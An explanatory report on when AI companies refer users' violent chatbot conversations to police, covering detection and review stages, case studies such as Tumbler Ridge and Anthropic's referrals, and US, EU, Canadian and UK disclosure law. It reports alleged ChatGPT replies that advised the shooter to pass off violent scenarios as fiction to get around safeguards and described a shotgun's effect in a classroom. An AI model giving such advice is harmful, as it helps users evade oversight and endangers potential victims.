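# How AI companies should handle conversations that signal violence, and why there is no agreed rule

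## How a conversation about violence reaches the police, or does not

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), scan users' conversations for signs of danger and sometimes find someone writing about hurting another person. This raises the question of when a company should report such a conversation to the police without being asked.

In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) define *proactive referral* as a company's decision to notify police or another authority about a user's private conversation without being asked. In the older route, detectives already suspect someone and come to the company with a warrant or an emergency request. In proactive referral, the suspicion begins with the company's own software and staff, and users can learn the criteria only from what the company publishes.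 Cheon and colleagues leave out reports that start from a public post or another user's tip, because those do not raise the same problem as words typed only to a machine.

There is no agreed rule for when an AI company should report a conversation about violence to the police, so each company largely decides for itself. Failing to report can leave a killing unprevented, but a report can also send police to the home of someone who was only angry at a chatbot. Both kinds of case made the news in 2026.

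### Five stages, and who holds the conversation at each

Cheon and colleagues divide the route from chat to courtroom into conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. The division is useful because it reflects who has the text. Only the company has it during the first three stages.

In the *conversation* stage, the user types, the model replies, and the company keeps both messages on its servers. Its software and employees can read the chat, unlike a paper diary kept in a drawer. People still tend to treat the chat as private, and it is private in the sense that they have not addressed it to a particular person or posted it for others to read.

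The next step is *detection*. An automated system scans the conversation and may put a *flag* on it, marking it as possibly dangerous, before any person has read it. The company kept the words to produce answers, and now it searches them for risk. Outsiders know little about what sets off a flag. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, relays an arrest report from a Florida case that describes monitoring for key phrases and potentially threatening content. *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, reports that a member of OpenAI's investigations team described something more like a trend detector, which creates an alert when a user seems to be moving into more frightening territory. If both accounts are accurate, the two designs would catch somewhat different people, because a phrase filter reacts to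 a single furious sentence, while a trend detector can react to a gradual change over weeks in which no one message stands out.

Flags that look severe go to *human review*, where company staff read the conversation and decide what to do about it. They compare it with the company's *referral threshold*, the level of seriousness, credibility and urgency at which it notifies the police. Sean Zadig, the chief information security officer at Yahoo, told the Times that judging urgency also means researching the user's home location, earlier posts on the service and elsewhere online, and any sign that the user could carry out the threat. A few employees may therefore end up with a small dossier on someone who doesn't know that anyone is reading the conversation.

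Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team and earlier at Google, pointed out that a search for "how to bomb" is cryptic, while a conversation gives reviewers a lot of context. He also listed people who trigger the system without good reason: fiction writers, people indulging a fantasy, and researchers who write credible-sounding threats to see how a chatbot handles them. These are *false positives*, people a company flags or refers although they were not going to commit violence.

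At *referral*, the company gives police all or part of the conversation, and perhaps account information. Police then decide whether to visit someone, and the company cannot take the information back.

The next stage is *subsequent use*, in which police pass the material to prosecutors and courts. The aim shifts from preventing harm to punishing somebody, and Cheon and colleagues argue that this shift needs its own justification. Even if a company was right to warn the police, it remains an open question whether the same chat should be used to convict the person who typed it. Their argument assumes that conversations with AI should serve only to produce responses unless someone can justify another use. They acknowledge that this is a normative choice and not a norm they observed among users. Someone who starts from public safety would put the burden of proof elsewhere, but the description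 of the stages does not depend on that choice.

The Washington Post found at least 12 criminal or civil cases in the United States over two years in which a party introduced chatbot conversations as evidence, according to Global Times' *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026). According to the same article, South Korean police investigating a series of drug killings treated the suspect's questions to ChatGPT about mixing drugs and alcohol as an important clue to intent. Neither example shows a company reporting a conversation to the police on its own initiative, since investigators who already have a suspect can get the logs by warrant.

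### What a company can do without calling the police

Most of the available responses don't involve the police. The mildest is for the model to refuse to help. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to help with illegal activities and to discourage real-world harm when a situation looks dangerous, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The company can also warn the user that the conversation breaks its rules, or the model can point the user to a crisis service.

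A company can also alert someone other than the police. Cheon and colleagues treat this as a separate pathway, in which the alert goes to a guardian, a contact the user chose in advance, or a crisis support service. They note that it mainly leads to care rather than an investigation. It probably suits self-harm better than violence against others, because the contact a user picks is likely to be a relative or close friend, and for some violent users that is the person in danger.

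A ban, which looks like the toughest of these measures, cuts off the user's access through that account, but it also stops the company from seeing what the user does next. The user can open another account or go to a competitor, and the ban does not alert anyone outside the company.

### The Las Vegas explosion and OpenAI's alert channel

OpenAI built part of its current process for handling conversations about violence after an attack that it learned about too late. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier from Colorado, parked a Tesla Cybertruck loaded with fuel and fireworks outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas and shot himself. The gunfire ignited the cargo. He was the only person who died, and seven bystanders were injured.

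When the police named him some days later, an investigator at OpenAI checked whether he had used ChatGPT and found that he had. According to The Star's article, five days before the explosion he had asked how much Tannerite, a dynamite-like material, he could legally buy, what calibre of gun would set it off, and where he could find supplies on his route from Colorado to Nevada. He had also asked which phones he could activate without giving personal information. OpenAI gave the logs to the Las Vegas police.

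In this case the police supplied a name and OpenAI then found the chats, the reverse of a proactive referral. Afterwards OpenAI created a channel on its internal messaging platform, called AutoInvestigator, that flags worrying activity among its users, who then numbered about 800 million a week. Referring people for violent plans seems to have been fairly new work for the team. Marple said that in his time there, the team mostly reported child-exploitation material to law enforcement, as federal law requires.

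### Tumbler Ridge

The new monitoring produced its best-known flag within six months, and OpenAI did not refer it to the police. Some facts of this case are much better established than others, and press coverage has often failed to distinguish between them.

OpenAI has confirmed that in June 2025 its abuse-detection systems flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, of British Columbia. The company considered telling law enforcement, decided against it, and banned the account for violating its policies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported OpenAI's account on 21 February 2026, less than two weeks after the attack.

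On 10 February Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her half-brother (some reports say stepbrother) at home in the remote town of Tumbler Ridge. She then went to the secondary school, where she killed five children and an educator before killing herself. Eight people died, not counting her. Early counts of the injured ranged from about 25 to 27.

What happened inside OpenAI in June 2025 is less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do. It said some read the messages as a sign of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders declined. Mother Jones (2026) wrote in April that OpenAI had later confirmed the sequence of actions the Journal had reported. The OpenAI statement described by The Standard covers the flag, the ban and the reason for not calling the police, while the Journal is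 the source for the size of the debate and the split among staff.

OpenAI gave its referral threshold as the reason, but news reports quote that threshold differently. The Standard quotes the company as requiring a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", while eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter’s Secret ChatGPT Account* (2026) has "credible and imminent". A believable plan with no date attached would be enough for a call under "or", but not under "and", which requires the plan to be close as well. The Standard adds that OpenAI's policy was to alert authorities only in cases of imminent risk, because broader alerts could cause unintended harm. This suggests that "and" is the better guide to how the company decided.

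If so, the threshold did not clearly fail in June 2025. The killings were eight months away, which few people would call imminent, and a rule that requires imminence will miss most people who plan slowly, however good the reviewers are. There may also have been no plan to find in June. OpenAI said it saw none that was credible and imminent, and according to the Journal, the employees who disagreed were reacting to signs of real-world violence, which fall short of a plan.

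Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had publicly named her as the suspect. eWEEK reports that this account evaded detection. So for some part of the eight months, a person whom staff had already discussed as a possible danger was using ChatGPT again without the company's knowledge.

OpenAI's vice president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, told the Canadian government that under its revised criteria the company would have referred the first account to the police, but it is unclear what the police would have done next. Mother Jones notes that local police already knew of other worrying behaviour by Van Rootselaar. A report may therefore have added little. It might equally have helped, because officers who already had concerns about her might have made more of the chats than OpenAI's reviewers, who had only the company's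 own information.

OpenAI said it worried about reporting people who turn out to have meant nothing by their words, because a police interrogation can be distressing. Marple, a former employee who now runs a nonprofit that studies AI risk, said the company was also reluctant to hand over evidence that could make its technology look bad, such as violent scenarios the chatbot had supplied. No public evidence shows that fear of embarrassment influenced the June decision, but the conflict of interest he described exists whether or not it did.

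In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted law enforcement to the account it had banned (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient." The family of a girl the attacker had seriously injured was already suing OpenAI for negligence.

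Until the autumn, the public argument was about OpenAI not calling the police. It widened in September to include what ChatGPT had written, when Mother Jones journalist Mark Follman published what he presented as exchanges between Van Rootselaar and the chatbot. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the alleged replies included a vivid description of how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and advice on getting around ChatGPT's safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. Follman returned to the material in November in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026), where he quotes one reply as "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it."

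These remain allegations. Mother Jones did not disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’*, 2026), and Follman said in late September that he was still trying to get answers from OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026). The allegations still had political effects. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant the government's existing digital safety bill or a separate law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

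Some coverage goes beyond the evidence. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that the attacker relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting and that OpenAI staff knew about those chat logs months before. OpenAI has confirmed only that its staff reviewed one account in June 2025. That review did not cover the second account, so what the reviewers should have seen depends on when each alleged exchange took place and in which account.

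If the advice about fiction is genuine, it hurts detection in particular. Reviewers have to let a lot of violent fiction through because most people who write it are harmless. If a chatbot teaches users to present a real question as a story, reviewers lose one of the few cues they have.

### When Anthropic did call

Seven months after the killings, on 4 September 2026, the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, used a police report it had obtained to report that Anthropic had made the opposite choice. On a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15, a semi-automatic rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told the Standard that he had been joking, and the police had neither arrested nor charged him by the time of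 the article. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) retells the story.

An Anthropic spokesperson called this the company's safeguards process "working as intended". That is hard to assess because more than three and a half days passed, over a weekend, between the message and the call, even though the man claimed to have a rifle and a named target. Perhaps the flag came late, or perhaps reviewers spent the time on the sort of research Zadig describes and concluded that the danger was not immediate. How well the system worked depends on which explanation is right, and Anthropic has not published a timeline.

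Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, citing an internal policy, writes Boguslaw, a reporter for The American Prospect. In his view, the company reported a user for speech and then withheld the evidence. More charitably, Anthropic may have been trying to hand over as little of a private conversation as it could. But a summary is a poor substitute for the text. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* reports that the company told officers the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". According to press reports, he said that he had the chief executive "in his sights". He may well have written more than has been made public, but the officers had no way to check the company's account. Marple thinks police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible, but police can hardly do so if they see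 only the employees' conclusion.

The Florida case moved faster and ended in an arrest. At 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs told Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. At 1:07 the next morning, she wrote that she had got a new gun. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) gives these times, citing the arrest report. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, and a review team read them because of their severity and reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident.

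She said she uses AI like a "diary", according to the Lee County sheriff, Carmine Marceno. Court records show a felony charge dated 30 September, four days after the first message, under a Florida statute on written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. Dellinger gives the maximum penalty as 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Constantin reported in early October that the court had appointed a public defender and set the arraignment for 2 November.

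The decision to refer these messages was much easier than the one in Tumbler Ridge. They named a target, the timing was immediate, and the second one mentioned a weapon. A reviewer applying OpenAI's old test could plausibly have referred her too. The case is uncomfortable because of the last of the five stages, when prosecutors charged her over the writing itself. The conversation Anthropic passed on as a warning also became the alleged crime. Where writing alone can lead to charges, a company that refers someone may expose them to prosecution as well as a police check.

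A third referral, this one international, became public at the start of December. On 24 November a man in his forties in Namyangju, a city near Seoul, wrote to Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight. Anthropic immediately passed the message and his user information to the FBI, which alerted the Korean police, and they traced him through his internet address, according to Kim (2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*. Officers arrived at about 11 a.m. on 2 December, with a special operations unit on standby, and found no explosives. He said that he had sworn at the chatbot as a joke because its answer had made him angry, and the police judged that he posed no danger and closed the matter on the spot. Global Times reports that they had not opened a formal case, while Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean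 police* (2026) cites The Korea Herald's report that the authorities were still considering whether he was criminally liable.

Eight days passed between the message and the visit, enough time for the man to use explosives if he had owned any. If Kim is right that Anthropic acted immediately, almost all of that time went into relaying the information between two countries' police forces and finding an address, so the company's speed makes little difference in a case like this.

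In San Francisco and in Namyangju, the supposed target was Anthropic. The company was judging a threat to its own people, which gives it good reason to be careful and also a reason to report on weaker evidence than it would if the target were a stranger. Its fear has some basis. Brinsa notes that days after the August messages, a man came into Anthropic's lobby and said that one of its executives was going to be killed, and guards intervened. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the San Francisco Standard he had some sympathy for the company, which faces liability if it stays silent and a crime follows. He also expected AI companies to face more pressure to over-disclose as more people come to hate them, and to report some users they know the police should not be targeting.

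How often this happens is unknown. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted the Florida conversation as at least the third of its kind to reach police since August, which would make the one in Namyangju at least the fourth. Boguslaw writes that Anthropic has begun to report threats routinely to police departments across the United States, though that covers all threats, not only those that users type to Claude. The known cases became public because an officer wrote a report or a journalist obtained one. A referral that ends with police talking politely to the user at home leaves much less of a record, and a flag that a reviewer dismisses leaves no record outside the company.

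## What the law permits, requires and leaves open

Anthropic reported the Claude user in San Francisco, OpenAI did not report the ChatGPT user in British Columbia, and both companies were probably within US law. The main federal statute allows, but does not require, a provider to give the authorities a private conversation in an emergency. European law comes closer to requiring such reports, but the requirement may not apply to chatbots.

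### The Stored Communications Act, step by step

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, when people were starting to leave messages on other people's computers and it was unclear whether the Constitution protected those messages. The Act covers two kinds of business that serve the public. An *electronic communication service* lets customers send and receive messages, as an email provider does, and a *remote computing service* stores or processes data for them. The Congressional Research Service's 2015 overview for lawmakers, *Stored Communications Act*, distinguishes section 2703, which governs how the police can force a company to hand over data, from section 2702, which stops the company from volunteering it and therefore covers proactive referral.

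Section 2702 generally prohibits a covered company from knowingly divulging the contents of a stored communication to anyone. "Contents" includes any information about the substance or meaning of a message, so a company needs a legal basis to share a summary, just as it does to share a transcript. Anthropic therefore disclosed contents when it told the San Francisco police what a user had written, even though it withheld the messages themselves. The prohibition on sharing account records, such as a name or an internet address, is narrower and covers only disclosure to government. Because section 2702 regulates only disclosure outside the company, it does not stop an automated system from flagging a chat or an employee from reading it.

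The emergency exception is in section 2702(b)(8) for contents and (c)(4) for records. A referral that includes both a chat and its author's name relies on both. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, a provider "may divulge" the material to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious physical injury and that the emergency calls for disclosure "without delay".

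"Good faith" means that the company's staff must honestly believe there is an emergency. They don't have to be right, and they don't need the probable cause that police must show a judge to get a warrant. A company that reports a man who was joking has broken no rule if its reviewers took him seriously. This standard puts little legal pressure on companies to avoid false positives. A user can sue over an unlawful disclosure, but most of the evidence about what the reviewers believed would be in the company's own files.

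The law requires less urgency than it used to. When Congress created the exception for message contents in 2001, it required companies to reasonably believe there was an "immediate danger". A year later it replaced reasonable belief with good faith and dropped "immediate". The words "without delay" remain, so a company must still think that waiting would be dangerous, but the violence need not be imminent. OpenAI's old threshold, a credible and imminent plan, was therefore probably stricter than the statute. Whether the law would have allowed a report in June 2025 depends on whose belief counts. The employees who reportedly read the messages as a sign of real-world violence could arguably have met the test. Leaders who saw no credible and imminent plan would have had more trouble claiming an emergency.

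The exception also limits who can receive the report to governmental entities, so it does not cover a warning to the person the user has threatened or to the user's parents, however urgent the danger. Section 2711 of the Act defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local body in the United States, which excludes foreign police. In the Namyangju case, Anthropic's report reached the Korean police through the FBI, which fits that definition. Read literally, the exception would also have required OpenAI to go through an American agency if it had wanted to pass the contents of the Tumbler Ridge chats to Canadian police.

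Section 2702 uses the word "may", so a company that stays silent does not violate it. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) want Congress to make clear that the key exceptions are permissive, which suggests they think the present wording leaves some room for argument. Liability for silence would have to come from other law, such as the negligence law the Tumbler Ridge family relies on, or a duty like the one California's *Tarasoff* decision placed on psychotherapists.

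Another exception lets a provider disclose what is necessary to protect its own "rights or property". It requires no emergency and does not restrict who receives the information. A threat to blow up Anthropic's headquarters plausibly qualifies, so a company has a second, looser ground for reporting threats against itself. Cheon and colleagues decline to use this exception as a benchmark for when referral is justified, because it is meant to protect the provider's interests rather than to prevent harm to people.

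A provider may also give police the contents of a conversation if it obtained them inadvertently and they appear to concern a crime. A company that scans chats to find dangerous ones would struggle to argue that it obtained their contents inadvertently.

The Act requires the attorney general to tell two congressional committees each year how many accounts were the subject of voluntary emergency disclosures to the Department of Justice, and to summarise the grounds for disclosure in cases that closed without charges. The count includes tips to the FBI but not those that go only to a city police department or a county sheriff, so the official figures can miss referrals like those in San Francisco and Florida.

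### Why it is unsettled whether the Act covers chatbots

Congress wrote the Act with a particular kind of message in mind, one that a company carries or stores for its customers. In a chatbot conversation, the customer is writing to the company's own software. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) argues that the Act probably applies anyway, but finds no reported decision that directly decides whether a one-on-one conversation with a chatbot is a protected communication.

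The case that federal communications privacy law covers AI chats is fairly strong. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, compares a chat to a website visit, in which a browser sends information to a server and gets data back with no human at the other end. She writes that courts have readily treated such exchanges as electronic communications for more than 20 years, and have counted search queries as contents. She sees no reason to treat prompts and replies differently.

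Pfefferkorn also points to a warrant for ChatGPT records that the US government obtained by citing the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes the case, in which child-exploitation investigators knew their suspect only by an online username. He had told an undercover investigator about his ChatGPT prompts, including one that asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and the warrant used that prompt to identify the account. Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the citations from his usual template for email warrants, which would make them weak evidence of what the government thinks.

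One argument against coverage is that the provider may count as a party to the conversation. The Act does not restrict government access to records held by a party, and section 2702 allows disclosure with the consent of "an addressee or intended recipient". If users are writing to Anthropic, the company can consent to disclosure, much as someone who receives a threatening letter can take it to the police. The bar on disclosure still applies if they are only using a tool that Anthropic runs, as people do when they write in an online document. In a January 2026 ruling in a lawsuit against OpenAI, reported by the National Law Review, Judge Stein observed that ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company. He was deciding what OpenAI had to hand over to its opponents and did not rule on the Act, but his wording shows how easily a court could treat users as writing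 to the company.

It is also unclear whether chatbot conversations fit the definitions that the bar relies on. For an electronic communication service, the bar protects messages in "electronic storage", which means temporary storage on the way to delivery or a backup copy. A chat history that the user keeps returning to is not clearly either. For a remote computing service, the bar protects material that the company holds solely to provide storage or processing, if the company has no authority to read it for other purposes. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2015 that there was little case law on this condition, but thought that a provider allowed to use messages for advertising, for example, would fall outside the bar. Chatbot companies may train models on conversations, and they search them for misuse, which could put them outside the bar too.

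A California appeal court took that reasoning further in *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), holding that Meta and Snap fall outside the Act because their business models let them access and use customers' information. The case then went to the state's Supreme Court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) lists it as pending. If the reasoning stands, courts could easily apply it to an AI company.

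Lawyers at a 2026 privacy conference agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots, according to Perkins Coie's summary of the discussion, *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*. They also acknowledged that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are technical and outdated.

Whether the Act applies makes little difference in a real emergency, because the Act permits referrals then anyway. It matters for conversations that are worrying but not urgent. If the Act does not apply, a company could report those too, subject to its promises to users and other privacy laws. If the Act does apply, a company gets closer to the limit of what the emergency exception allows each time it lowers its threshold for referral. OpenAI's revised criteria, under which it says it would have reported the Tumbler Ridge account, may already be near that limit.

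The Constitution does not supply the missing rule. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so it generally does not prevent a private company from voluntarily reporting what it finds. It could limit what police may demand afterwards, but according to the Congressional Research Service, federal courts had apparently not decided as of May 2026 whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. The Supreme Court has since decided *Chatrie*, a case about phone location data, but an article on Best Lawyers, a directory of attorneys, warns that the decision does not by itself protect a chat log.

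### Child sexual abuse material: a duty to report, but no duty to look

Congress has already imposed a reporting duty on providers for one type of content. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, a provider that obtains "actual knowledge" of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to law enforcement. Congress raised the fines in 2024, according to Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users now faces up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report, and up to $1 million for a later one.

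The duty begins only once the company knows. Under subsection (f), which Zachary Kaufman's website reproduces, nothing in the section requires a provider to monitor its users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for violations. A company that looks hard therefore takes on more reporting obligations than one that never looks. Congress softened this with an exemption, described by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, from civil and criminal liability for reporting and preserving material, unless the provider acts intentionally or recklessly.

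Section 2258A, the federal law on reporting child sexual exploitation, requires a provider to report an apparent violation that has already occurred but only permits it to report facts suggesting that someone is planning one. Arguments for a similar duty to report violence often cite this law, but threats of violence are nearly always about something that hasn't happened yet. Even in the area where Congress was strictest, it left the reporting of plans to the company's judgement. Reviewers can also often recognise an illegal image from the image alone, while the danger in a violent message usually depends on who wrote it and why.

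US law does not require companies to keep conversations readable either. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes a WhatsApp mode, launched by Meta on 13 May 2026, in which the company cannot read a user's exchange with its AI. A provider with this design avoids most of the dilemma about referral but loses the chance to notice someone planning an attack.

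### What the states require

The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* reported in April 2026 that US chatbot companies had no legal duty to alert law enforcement when their systems flagged potential violence. The two state laws it names, in California and New York, create no such duty. They apply to companion chatbots, which are designed to maintain something like a relationship with the user, and their safety provisions concern self-harm.

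California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires chatbot operators to have a protocol that prevents the chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content and refers users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also send the state an annual report that includes the number of these referrals but no information that identifies users. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to direct the user to help. An operator can comply with both laws without disclosing the user's name to anyone outside the company. Neither law's protocol applies to a user who writes about killing a classmate but doesn't mention hurting himself.

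Some states have older crime-reporting laws that apply to everybody. Ohio, for instance, makes it an offence to knowingly fail to report a felony that "has been or is being committed". Those words don't cover an attack that someone is only planning.

If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a state probably cannot order companies to give conversations to its police when federal law forbids it. A state duty to report would have to stay within the act's emergency exception, or Congress would have to widen that exception.

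### The European Union, Canada and the United Kingdom

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, already requires hosting services to report suspected threats to life. The duty applies when a service becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety of a person" has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The service must promptly inform the authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which country is concerned, it must notify the authorities where it is established or has its legal representative, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

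Article 18 requires only suspicion and does not mention imminence, so a company following it could not withhold a report merely because the user had not set a date. Breaches of the Digital Services Act can lead to fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Like the American law on child abuse material, the Act imposes no *general monitoring duty*, meaning an obligation to search all users' content for signs of wrongdoing. According to its preamble, Article 18 gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible offenders.

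These rules bind a chatbot company only if it counts as a hosting service, meaning one that stores information "provided by, and at the request of" a user. The user provides the prompts, and a service that saves them in a chat history arguably stores them at the user's request. But the company's model generates the replies, and storage may be only incidental to producing them. Shared chat links and public galleries of user-made chatbots look much more like hosting than private chats do. It is also unclear when a company "becomes aware" of a message. Awareness is easier to establish if an employee has read the message than if an automated system flagged it and nobody opened the flag.

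If Article 18 does not apply, European data protection law still leaves room for voluntary reports. According to the preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that holds data has a legitimate interest in notifying authorities, in individual cases, of possible criminal acts or threats to public security. Referrals already seem to reach European police, since Christakis's examples include an armed call-out in Strasbourg.

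Canadian law permits disclosure without requiring it. Under section 7(3)(e) of the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, the federal privacy law for business, a company may disclose personal information without consent to anyone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or safety. Unlike its American counterpart, this rule could therefore cover a warning to the intended victim. The company must then inform the user of the disclosure in writing without delay.

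A separate provision, section 7(3)(d), lets a company disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. The provision does not require the company to notify the user, so companies may prefer it for referrals to police. Canadian privacy law therefore probably allowed OpenAI to make a report in June 2025 if its staff had reasonable grounds, but it did not require one. Bill C-34, the government's pending digital safety legislation, could change this.

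UK law imposes no general duty to report a planned crime, and UK data protection law allows companies to share personal data to prevent crime or respond to an emergency. But under section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000, a person who has information that they know or believe might help prevent an act of terrorism commits an offence if, without a reasonable excuse, they fail to disclose it as soon as reasonably practicable. "Person" in British statutes normally includes a company. A reviewer who reads a credible plan for an ideological attack may therefore have a duty to report it that would not arise if the motive were a private grudge.

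| Jurisdiction | Permitted | Required | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Disclosure to a US governmental entity on a good-faith belief in an emergency | Reports of known child sexual abuse material; no duty for threats of violence | Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots |
| California and New York | Emergency disclosure under federal law | Self-harm protocols for companion chatbots | How far a state could require reports without conflicting with federal law |
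| European Union | Voluntary reports of possible crimes in individual cases | Hosting services must report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | Whether a private chatbot is a hosting service, and whether an automated flag counts as awareness |
| Canada | Disclosure in an emergency, or on reasonable grounds to suspect a crime | Written notice to the user after an emergency disclosure; no duty to report threats | Whether pending legislation will add a duty |
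| United Kingdom | Sharing data to prevent crime or respond to an emergency | Disclosure of information that might prevent terrorism | When a company, as opposed to an employee, knows enough |

### Whether words typed only to a chatbot can be a crime

The Florida arrest raised the question of whether someone can commit the crime of making a threat if the only recipient is a machine. The disclosure laws do not address this. The relevant Florida statute, section 836.10, makes it a felony to send, post or transmit a written or electronic threat to kill or injure another person, or to carry out a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. The statute applies when the threat is made "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person."

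Under the Florida law, the threat does not have to reach its target. An earlier version required the writer to send the threat to the person threatened or to that person's family. In *J.A.W. v. State* (2016), a Florida appeal court therefore threw out a case against a juvenile who had posted on Twitter about shooting up a school. Legislators rewrote the law two years later to remove that requirement.

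Prosecutors can argue that a chat fits the new wording because Anthropic's staff may view flagged messages and in this case did. That is a good argument on a plain reading of "may be viewed", but the same reading would also cover a violent diary entry saved to an online document that the hosting company's employees can open. A court that found this absurd could read "another person" as someone the writer expected, or at least had reason to expect, to see the words.

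The First Amendment sets a further limit, because it protects a great deal of violent talk. It does not protect *true threats*, which are serious expressions that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. Colorado had convicted him under a test that required only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the state must also prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view the words as threatening violence.

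Counterman's messages frightened the woman who received them. A user who sincerely believes that only software will process their words has a better defence, because they may not have thought of anyone who could feel threatened. That defence weakens if the user knew that staff read alarming conversations. A company that explains its monitoring clearly therefore gives users fairer warning, but also makes it easier to prosecute those who type threats anyway.

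An older case offers users some support. In *United States v. Alkhabaz* (1997), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of charges against a student who had exchanged emails with another man about their fantasies of violence against women and girls. The court found that the two men had not sent the messages to intimidate anyone or to achieve something through intimidation. A private exchange with a chatbot looks similar. However, the decision concerns a federal statute, and Florida's courts do not have to follow it.

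These defences all concern cases in which the message itself is the alleged crime. They offer much less protection when prosecutors use a chat as evidence of something else. In the criminal case over the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, the government cited the defendant's alleged question to ChatGPT about whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. Prosecutors could use the question as evidence even though it threatened nobody.

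## What the companies say they will report

US law mostly lets AI companies decide whether to report a violent conversation, so users who want to know what a company will report have to look at what it has published. Among the large American companies, OpenAI has published the most detailed rule, which it has loosened since deciding not to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

### How OpenAI's rule changed

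OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on 26 August, about two months after it banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's first account. Most of the notice concerns users in distress, but one paragraph deals with danger to other people. When OpenAI detects users planning to harm others, a small team reviews their conversations and can ban their accounts. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company "may refer" the case to law enforcement. OpenAI said it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

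O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, gave the next version in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, on 26 February 2026, sixteen days after the killings. She wrote that in June 2025 the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold, which supports the stricter of the two wordings that news reports had quoted. She added that OpenAI had since made its criteria "more flexible", because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack.

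O'Leary does not date this change, but she mentions revisions over "the past several months" and says that OpenAI brought in outside experts "several months ago". The company had therefore probably begun to loosen its rule before the attack. If the new criteria were in force by then, OpenAI had a record of a banned account that met them. O'Leary writes that the company would refer the account if it were "discovered today", but she does not mention any review of closed accounts under the new criteria.

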